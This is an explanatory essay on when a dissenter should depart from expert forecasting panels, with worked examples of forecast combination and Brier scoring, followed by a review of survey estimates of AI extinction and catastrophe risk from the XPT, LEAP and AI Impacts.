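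Outsiders sometimes find a mistake in a report by forecasting specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) presents the first results, from a panel that included 339 experts.

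One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario. They used the figure as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies do.

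But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not that probability. The two can differ widely. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, noticed the problem and raised it with the institute. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Bouchard then passed the argument to another forum member, who writes under the name titotal. The full account comes from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, who separates three questions that the report had mixed up:

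- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose rapid progress. A footnote described this as a question about the probability of what panellists would choose, but the main text reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress itself.

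We can see the difference with numbers that titotal uses. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so she should answer 36%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. So a rational expert who believes 23% could have answered 36% or 20%, depending on a rule that most people wouldn't think about in the middle of a long survey.

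Some respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread the question. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, on AI use in schools, because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger still defended the design. He argued that people may disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened, so nobody can objectively score a forecast of it, but anyone can count the panel's votes. He also said that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence supported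 each of them. titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question, but would have asked for the probability directly and added a separate question that could be scored.

The correction leaves us unsure what the experts believed. If they all misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, 23% is correct. If they all answered it as written and expected 10% of the panel to choose wrongly in either case, their answer of 23% implies a belief of about 16%. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, it implies only about 4%. Both lower figures mean that the experts expected even slower progress relative to the company heads, so the mistake doesn't support a reader who thinks the panel underestimated AI.

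Bouchard and titotal were right about how the report presented a survey, which shows that careful outsiders can correct specialists on a point like this. That doesn't mean either of them would predict AI progress better than the panel.

### Mistakes and differences of judgement

Bouchard also complained that calling one scenario "slow" would push respondents towards expecting too much, but this didn't lead to the same kind of correction. The scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. Bouchard thought there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would have all the abilities in this scenario by the end of 2030, while some other people thought it had already reached that level in 2025. Rereading the question couldn't settle this disagreement,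 because it was about AI itself.

The vote-share error was different because anyone could compare the question with the sentence that reported the answers. A mistake is demonstrable if a critic can show it using only facts and rules the forecasters accept, as the patient does when she uses the doctor's own figures. The forecasters should correct such a mistake even if they still disagree with the critic about everything else. If they refuse, a third party with no knowledge of the subject can check who is right.

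Differences of judgement remain after everyone has checked the arithmetic. In the XPT, the median superforecaster thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction by 2100. Toby Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as great an existential risk as nuclear war. Existential risk includes more than extinction, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ord and the superforecasters disagree about how likely someone is to cause each disaster and how well people would survive it, and neither side has broken a rule of probability.

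A dissenter who finds a demonstrable mistake can confidently correct the panel's forecast by the amount of the mistake, even without expertise. But if they only disagree about how much each consideration matters, they have another opinion, which they have to weigh against the panel's. People often describe this kind of disagreement as an error by the panel. For example, "They ignored how fast the technology is improving" sounds like it points out an error, but the forecasters may have considered the speed of improvement and thought it less important.

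A useful test is to explain the supposed mistake in a few sentences and ask whether the forecasters would have to admit it. If the explanation needs a phrase such as "surely" or "any sensible person would give more weight to", the supposed mistake is probably a difference of judgement.

### Why the charge rarely works against superforecasters

Anyone who regularly ignored base rates or confused conditional and unconditional probabilities would probably have scored too badly to become a superforecaster. Domain experts aren't selected for their forecasting scores, so an outsider is more likely to find elementary mistakes in their forecasts.

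One example shows how a reader can check a group's forecasts for consistency. Rodriguez and Harris discuss with Karger a later project in which people who were sceptical about AI risk debated people who were worried about it. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%. They gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, they would raise the risk to 1%. Their forecast for the case where it doesn't happen, *x*, must then satisfy

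0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

so *x* is about 0.09%. That is slightly below 0.1%, as it should be, because not seeing the warning sign is mildly reassuring. The sceptics' numbers fit together, although they could still all be too low.

Outsiders can also see a mistake where there is none. For example, the median forecasts for separate causes of extinction don't have to add up to the median for extinction from any cause. Suppose three people forecast two risks. One gives them 3% and 0.1%, another gives them 0.1% and 3%, and the third gives both 0.1%. The median for each risk is 0.1%, but the median total is 3.1%. A critic who added the two medians would get 0.2% and accuse the group of leaving out almost all of the risk, even though each person's forecasts were consistent.

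Other possible errors in superforecasters' reasoning are harder to demonstrate. They may start from the wrong base rate for a new technology, or be careless about the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, a difference that hardly affected their past scores. They may also rely on a general feeling about how dangerous the world is. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This could be reasonable if all the risks depend on how well societies cope with disasters, but it could also mean that participants' general optimism or pessimism influenced all their answers.

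A dissenter who suspects one of these problems needs evidence about the subject, such as a better reference class or a reason past cases no longer apply. Pointing out that many experts are bad at statistics won't help, since these forecasters are probably better at it than the dissenter.

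## Weighing your own evidence and setting a number

Someone who finds a real fault in a panel forecast, such as a limited record, a bad incentive or a mistake in reasoning, still has to show that their own number is better. Lewis asks people who debunk experts, "How are you better?" He thinks most of them have no good answer.

### Faults that don't help the dissenter

Some faults that a dissenter finds in experts also apply to the dissenter. If political ideology distorts economists' beliefs, it probably distorts those of amateur economists too, and the amateurs have less data to check their beliefs against. Similarly, a dissenter who has never made a scored prediction can't claim a better record than experts who have predicted badly, and the experts still know more about the subject.

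Experts can also have a fault that laypeople lack and still be more accurate. Drug companies want to sell their drugs whether or not the drugs work, so their studies deserve some suspicion. But as Lewis points out, a company can get a drug approved more easily if it works, so the studies' results still depend partly on whether it does. A well-read layperson with no money at stake may be a worse judge of the drug than the company's own scientists.

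A dissenter who knows more than one group of experts may still know less than another. Public health experts generally know a lot about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own. Someone who notices this gap isn't therefore the authority on nicotine, because a few specialists in neighbouring fields have probably studied it. If those specialists also disagree with the dissenter, the first group's gap in knowledge doesn't help the dissenter's case. Lewis is especially suspicious of explanations for expert error that are so general they dismiss everyone who could correct the dissenter.

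Many dissenters rely instead on a simple argument that seems to settle the matter. A student in an introductory economics course might conclude that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, since firms won't employ people whose work is worth less than the wage. Yet 38 leading American economists in a survey were split fairly evenly on whether a minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and they leaned in favour of it overall. They all know the introductory argument, but they probably weren't all persuaded by it because they also know things the student doesn't, for example that employers who face little competition for staff can pay people less than their work is worth.

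One critic of Lewis objects that an expert's arguments should sometimes count against that expert. Suppose we think Geoff and Hilda are equally good judges of sleeping pills, and then Geoff defends his view with homeopathy. It would be strange to go on trusting them equally. But a crank can use the same move against every mathematician who rejects his proof. By the test from the last section, it is fair to trust Geoff less if a third party could recognise his mistake without taking a side on sleeping pills, but not if his conclusion is the only sign that he reasoned badly.

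Lewis's question also sets a higher bar than some dissenters need to meet. A person has to be better than the panel to replace its number with their own, but they can adjust that number slightly if their mistakes are different enough from the panel's.

### Evidence the experts may not have

A dissenter with new data or a new argument can sometimes be ahead of the experts for a while, because knowledge takes time to spread. Lewis thinks most people who believe they are in this position are wrong. The experts may know the dissenter's point and consider it too weak to discuss, it may already be in a paper the dissenter hasn't read, or it may not bear on the question.

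He suggests that the dissenter should try to forecast what the experts would think if they knew about the evidence, and allow for the tendency to overrate one's own ideas. Suppose a panel says 3%, and the dissenter expects it to say 15% if it accepts a new finding and to stay at 3% otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that it would accept the finding, the dissenter's credence should be

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.4%.

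The dissenter can test how strong the evidence is by publishing it. If informed people change their minds, it was as strong as it seemed. Bouchard and titotal's complaint about the LEAP report passed this test when the institute corrected the text. Lewis also describes a bet for cases where nobody has reacted yet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view, and otherwise the contrarian pays it.

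It matters whether the people who didn't move had read the argument. Suppose a careful reader would have a 60% chance of changing their mind if the argument is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. If five people read it independently and none of them moves, the odds that it is good fall by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 58.

Five people who never read the argument provide no evidence about it. People who do read it also share assumptions, so five rejections count for less than this calculation suggests. But a dissenter who puts every rejection down to the reader's bias is no longer testing the argument.

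Siding with a minority of experts is safer than disagreeing alone. A lone dissenter may have misunderstood something basic, but that is less likely if several trained people have examined the same evidence and reached a similar conclusion. Those experts can also answer technical objections that a layperson couldn't.

The pooled forecast may already include the minority's opinion. Suppose nine experts say 1% and one says 30%. Their mean is 3.9%. A reader who gives the outlier twice the weight of each other expert gets 6.3%. To reach 30%, the reader would have to ignore the other nine, and would need a strong reason to think they are all wrong.

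The reader's agreement with the minority may not add evidence either. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that an adviser who shares someone's biases will tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who learned the subject from the minority's blog, or chose those experts because they sounded right, hasn't confirmed the minority's view by agreeing with it.

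### People who seem to pick their disagreements well

Some people may be good at noticing when the experts are wrong, but Lewis thinks that the best of them are at most like an "epistemic venture capitalist". A venture capitalist can get rich even if most investments fail, because a few return many times what they cost. Similarly, a contrarian whose bold claims are usually wrong may still find a few important truths that everyone else missed.

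This can be a good way to look for ideas, but it's a bad way to set credences. Suppose a contrarian defends claims to which experts give a 5% chance, and a quarter of these claims turn out to be true. The expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast for each claim | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 90%, as a confident contrarian would say | 0.61 |
| 5%, copied from the experts | 0.23 |
| 25%, the contrarian's actual success rate | 0.19 |

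The confident contrarian does much worse than someone who copies the experts, despite having noticed something real. The best forecast is five times the experts' number but still below 50%. Lewis agrees that confidence in a consensus should fall when a good contrarian attacks it, but not so far that people adopt the contrarian's view.

Some successful contrarians were also just lucky, a point Lewis credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. If a thousand people each make five claims that have a 10% chance of being true, about nine will get at least three right. Those nine may become famous for their judgement, while the others are forgotten.

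Readers of Lewis's essay disagreed about Yudkowsky's record. One said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record and took this as evidence against modesty. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky admits to losing a lot of bets. A third credited him with some striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions and academic fields go wrong. They all relied on a handful of remembered cases, so none of them could settle the question.

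In a public debate with Lewis on a related question in 2018, Oliver Habryka, who works on online discussion platforms, argued that people can recognise good reasoning before they see its results. They considered someone who searches the web for a couple of hours and concludes, contrary to the intelligence agencies, that Iraq doesn't have chemical or nuclear weapons. Lewis thought that hearing this from a stranger should barely change your view, because thousands of people have looked into the question and many know far more. By symmetry, reaching the same conclusion through your own search should barely change your view either.

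Habryka would have given the searcher perhaps a 20% to 30% chance of being right, even without knowing them well. He would give more weight to a friend whose methods he had seen than to a professor whose methods he hadn't. By analogy, he said a physicist who has watched one building go up would understand why it stands, and could design the next one better than a traditional builder who only knows which earlier buildings stayed standing. He thinks many academics lack habits, such as making quick numerical estimates, that give people a similar advantage on many subjects.

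Lewis agreed that such habits help but doubted that Habryka's friends were so much better than specialists. He argued that anyone whose judgement is that good on many subjects should be able to show a public record of being right repeatedly, and he rarely saw one.

Superforecasters often predict well in subjects they haven't specialised in, which supports part of Habryka's argument. But the Good Judgment Project identified them by scoring thousands of forecasts, not by listening to how they reasoned. We also judge the Iraq example in hindsight, knowing that inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. People have less reason to remember the web searches that led someone to reject experts who were right. Habryka and Lewis both wanted more people to bet on their beliefs, which would record their failures as well as their successes.

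### Keeping score

A dissenter can start keeping a record of their disagreements at any time. For each one, they should write down the exact question, its resolution date, the panel forecast, their own estimate, their final credence and their reason for disagreeing. They should record every disagreement before the outcome is known, or they will mostly remember the successes. The reasons may show, for example, that they do well when they have newer data but badly when they suspect a bad incentive.

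Here is a short record with Brier penalties:

| Panel | Own estimate | Did it happen? | Panel's penalty | Dissenter's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 35% | No | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 20% | No | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.25** | **0.17** |

The dissenter's seemingly comfortable lead comes from one question, the one in the first row. Without it, the panel averages 0.12 and the dissenter 0.17.

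A randomly chosen member of a crowd of forecasters has a fair chance of beating the crowd's combined forecast on any one question, even if the combined forecast is better over many. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) analyses almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts and finds that the combined forecast beat every member less than 2% of the time and beat most members less than 70% of the time.

The number of questions needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose a dissenter's estimates are always exactly right, are close to 50%, and differ from the panel's by 20 percentage points. The dissenter's expected advantage is 0.2² = 0.04 per question, but luck typically moves the advantage on a single question by about 0.2. Over about 100 independent questions, the expected advantage is twice the typical random error in the average. If the gap is 40 points, 25 questions are enough. A real dissenter,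 whose estimates aren't perfect, would need more.

### The best weight on your own estimate

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out in 1969 how to combine two forecasts when we know how large their errors tend to be. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research on the subject, gives the general version. We can apply it to log-odds, where an error is the distance between a forecast and the log-odds that an ideal judge would reach from the evidence. Let

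- *s* be the typical size of the panel's error,
- *t* be the typical size of the dissenter's error, and
- *c* be the covariance of the two errors, which equals their correlation multiplied by *s* and *t*.

We assume that neither forecast is biased, so the errors average out to zero over many questions. If the dissenter gives their own estimate a weight of *w* and the panel forecast a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the result is

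*w*²*t*² + (1 − *w*)²*s*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*c*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

*w* = (*s*² − *c*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*c*).

The table applies this to a panel that says 3% and a dissenter whose own estimate is 30%. An error of 1 means the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 2 by a factor of about 7.4.

| Situation | *s* | *t* | Correlation | *w* | Final credence |
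|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dissenter's error is twice the panel's | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.1% |
| The same, but they share more of their errors | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| A fault doubles only the panel's error | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10.3% |
| A fault doubles both errors | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.1% |

In the first row, *c* is 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so *w* is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 4 − 1) = 0.125. With that weight, which is the best one, the typical error is only about 3% smaller than the panel's alone.

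The last two rows illustrate Lewis's question with numbers. The panel has become equally unreliable in both, but the dissenter's final credence rises only if their own estimate doesn't have the same fault.

The weight on one's own estimate is zero when the correlation equals *s*/*t*. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, which would mean moving away from one's own estimate. A dissenter who isn't sure of the inputs should treat a negative weight as zero. If the errors are independent, neither side's weight reaches zero. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, conclude that even an expert who is much more accurate than a group can improve by giving the group a little weight.

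If a dissenter thinks there is a 12.5% chance that their whole model is right and the panel's is wrong, they should average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. This gives 6.4%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.1%.

### Where the inputs come from

For questions that resolve soon, a scored record can show whether a dissenter's forecasts add anything to the experts'. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019), a paper on measuring financial risk, describes the usual test. To apply it here, a researcher would find the weights on the two sets of forecasts that would have best fitted past outcomes, then check whether the results are consistent with a weight of one on the experts' forecasts and zero on the dissenter's. If they are, there is no good evidence that the dissenter adds anything. Giving the dissenter a fixed weight anyway may make the combined forecast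 worse. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) warns that this can happen when one forecast already contains the useful information in the other.

However, weights estimated from past errors are often unreliable. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. One reason is that correlations between errors are hard to measure. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods which ignored these correlations did better in large comparisons. But those researchers were combining forecasts they already thought worth combining, so their results don't justify giving an amateur the same weight as a panel. Ignoring the correlation also gives the less accurate side more weight. In the first two rows of the table, it would raise the dissenter's weight to 0.2.

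For a question about 2100, there is no suitable record, so the dissenter has to guess the size of the panel's error, the size of their own, and how correlated the two are. The spread of opinion within the panel gives a rough idea of its members' errors, though it would miss any error they all share. The dissenter's own error is probably at least as large as the spread among people with similar knowledge. To judge the correlation, they can ask how many of their facts and arguments came from the same sources as the panel's.

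Rough guesses can be enough. Suppose the dissenter thinks their error is two to three times the panel's and the correlation is between 0 and 0.5. The best weight on their own estimate is then between 0 and 0.2, which gives a final credence between 3% and 5%. The dissenter can't say which number in that range is right, but 20% is clearly too high.

A dissenter can easily choose inputs that produce the answer they wanted. To guard against this, they can choose the inputs before calculating the result, or ask someone who doesn't care about the question to choose them. They can also work backwards, because anyone's final credence, including Alexander's 20–25%, implies a weight on their own estimate. In the example, a dissenter who settles on 20% has given their own estimate about 80% of the weight. With a correlation of 0.25, that would be right only if the panel's typical error were more than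 one and a half times theirs. They can then ask themselves whether they would make that claim in front of the panel.

### Correcting a known bias

The formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If the panel's forecasts do tend to be too high or too low, the dissenter should correct for that before choosing a weight. Bates and Granger recommend this order, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

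Suppose events to which a panel gives 3% have happened 6% of the time, over enough questions to rule out luck. The dissenter should first change the panel's 3% to 6%. With a weight of 0.125 on their own 30%, their final credence is then 7.5%. If they instead tried to fix the bias by giving themselves more weight, the size of the correction would depend on their own estimate, which has nothing to do with how biased the panel is. Once they have corrected the bias, they can't also use it as a reason to trust themselves more.

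The same applies to the dissenter's own biases. Lewis imagines that Adam's credences are 40 points too high. If Beatrice knows this, she can subtract 40 points and treat him as an equal again. If nobody knows it, the possibility that he is biased gives her no reason to favour her own view, because she could be just as biased in the other direction.

### Reporting one number and acting on another

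By this point the dissenter has two numbers, for example their own estimate of 30% and a final credence of 4%. They should report the first to anyone collecting opinions, because the second already takes the panel's forecast into account.

If people publish only the estimates they hold after talking to each other, the group's average can be less accurate, even when the discussion reduces the average individual error. Suppose an ideal judge would say 5%, and three people's own estimates are 1%, 5% and 12%. Their average is 6%, one point off. After they talk, the most worried person has persuaded the others to raise their estimates, and all three say 8%. In squared percentage points, the average individual error has fallen from about 22 to 9, but the error of the group's average has risen from 1 to 9. Someone who collects only the new numbers gets a worse forecast and can't see that the three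 disagreed.

Pilgrim and Becker find this pattern in theory and in data from six earlier publications. People usually became more accurate after communicating, even in groups whose average became less accurate.

It's best to give both numbers and label them: "From the arguments I know, I would estimate 30%, but after considering the panel I believe 4%." A friend who only wants to know whether to buy insurance needs the 4%, because they won't combine it with anything else. The dissenter should also use the 4% for their own decisions, including bets.

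A person can act on their final credence and still investigate a minority view. A theory with a 4% chance of being right may be worth a year of research if it would matter a great deal, even though an even-odds bet on it would be foolish. In his debate with Lewis, Habryka argued that a mathematics student who protests that a strange axiom can't be true, and tries to show why, will probably learn more than one who accepts it because mathematicians do. Lewis had no objection, provided that the student would give the mathematicians' answer if something important depended on it. But he complained that most people who claim to be only exploring an idea would stick with it even then.

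## What experts and superforecasters say about AI extinction

The weighting method in the last section starts from a panel forecast. Several groups have forecast the chance of human extinction from AI, or something close to it, and the highest median is about two hundred times the lowest. Some of that gap exists because the groups answered different questions, and the rest is real disagreement. A layperson has to separate the two before deciding whether they disagree with "the experts".

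### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two numbers, but the numbers given here match the institute's later report on accuracy and fit the tables of results. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. Others worked on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

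The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then combined superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups could challenge each other. Finally, each combined team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could change their own forecasts throughout.

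Forecasters could win cash prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better. For the questions about 2100, the institute used a form of reciprocal scoring.

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeats median forecasts published in The Economist. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at about 2.1%. The median AI expert put them at 3% and 12%. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

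Both groups thought that people would probably survive an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was about a fifth of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was a quarter. Dividing one median by the other gives only a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, but that estimate is useful when a survey asks only about catastrophe.

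The superforecasters rated AI as more likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war or engineered pathogens. They put the chance at 0.38%, which people often cite as a reason not to worry about AI, but their median for extinction from any cause was only 1%. They disagreed with the AI experts about how big the danger from AI was, and much less about whether it ranked high among the dangers to human survival.

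The participants stopped updating these forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The gap in the XPT may have arisen because the two groups hadn't listened to each other. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this and other explanations in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 AI risk sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk. Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

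Over about eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics put in an average of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute took this as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement came from a lack of effort or understanding. It is especially hard to say that the sceptics dismissed the worry without looking at it, given their 80 hours. The concerned group's lower average is less informative, because many of its members already worked on the subject.

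The institute next considered whether the two sides expected different things to happen soon. If they did, the disagreement should shrink as events proved one side wrong. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was the earlier question of whether an independent body would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. But the participants' answers implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Even if the body did find that AI systems had these abilities, the sceptics' forecast would still have been about 1%.

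Different expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond. The institute asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

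The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, which is 250 times the 0.12% chance the sceptics gave to a single bad outcome over a shorter period.

The institute also found signs of a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theory and pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Neither starting point can be shown to be wrong, because the two sides share no rule for choosing which comparison to use.

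The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how common either view is. The project is more useful as evidence of why the two sides disagree. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, a layperson probably won't learn from the next few years of news which side was right.

### The newest panel forecasts

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about AI catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

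The difference is larger in the near term. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%, so the median was about twelve times as high with rapid progress. By 2050 they were 1% and 5%. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

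Neither 2% nor 10% is the experts' overall forecast, because both depend on a condition. Suppose an expert gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2%, 5% and 10% in the three cases. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.1%.

Whatever chances she gives the scenarios, the result has to lie between 2% and 10%. That is lower than the unconditional 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. LEAP's panel is much larger and consists of different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It does suggest that "what AI experts think" depends a good deal on which experts the organisers recruit.

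The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

The published summary gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, but it gives all three groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently take some dangers from AI seriously, so their low numbers in the XPT probably reflect doubts about how a harmful event would grow into one that kills nearly everyone.

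The ninth wave's headline forecasts concern catastrophe and don't include a median for extinction. The tenth wave covered possible benefits, such as longer lives and fewer deaths from disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A search found no panel forecast of AI extinction newer than the XPT's medians from 2022, so those are the ones to compare with.

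A reader can roughly update the XPT's extinction forecasts by assuming that extinction is still a fifth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe. LEAP's 2% risk of catastrophe would then mean an extinction risk of about 0.4% to 0.5%, and its 10% would mean about 2% to 2.5%. The proportion may be higher in the rapid scenario, because an AI that surpasses people at everything might also be more capable of killing the survivors of a catastrophe.

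### What AI researchers answer

The figure that journalists quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a similarly severe and lasting way. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

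Grace's team collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean rose by about an eighth, which is probably a better indication of how much opinion had changed than the doubling of the median. Most people answer a question like this with a round number, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answer. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, only just enough to put the median there.

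The answers are hard to compare with the XPT's for two reasons. The question has no end date, so a researcher who expects disaster in 2300 should count it. The question also includes permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive in large numbers but lose control of their future. The adversarial collaboration showed that these two changes can make a large difference to forecasts, even those of sceptics.

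People often leave out the definition when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns about superhuman AI, describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", which is not what the researchers said. A similar number in the news came from one person, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. His claim is far stronger than the survey's median because it is specifically about extinction and covers only the next decade.

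The results also depend on who answered. Grace's team invited 19,874 people for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

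Some people decline to take part in surveys because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and refused to answer it. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates are too high. But researchers who find the subject frightening may also avoid such surveys, and nobody knows how the 90% who didn't respond would have answered.

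Even a complete survey wouldn't settle how much to trust the answers. A researcher who makes image recognition faster knows a lot about AI but may never have studied how it could harm people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Their forecasts could be too low because they don't know the arguments. But they may also have avoided the influence of spending years among people who find those arguments convincing.

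Researchers who give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability may still worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three types of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Neither result contradicts the AI Impacts median, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening eventually and still worry more about something likely to happen next year.

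### What people who work on the danger answer

People who work in AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

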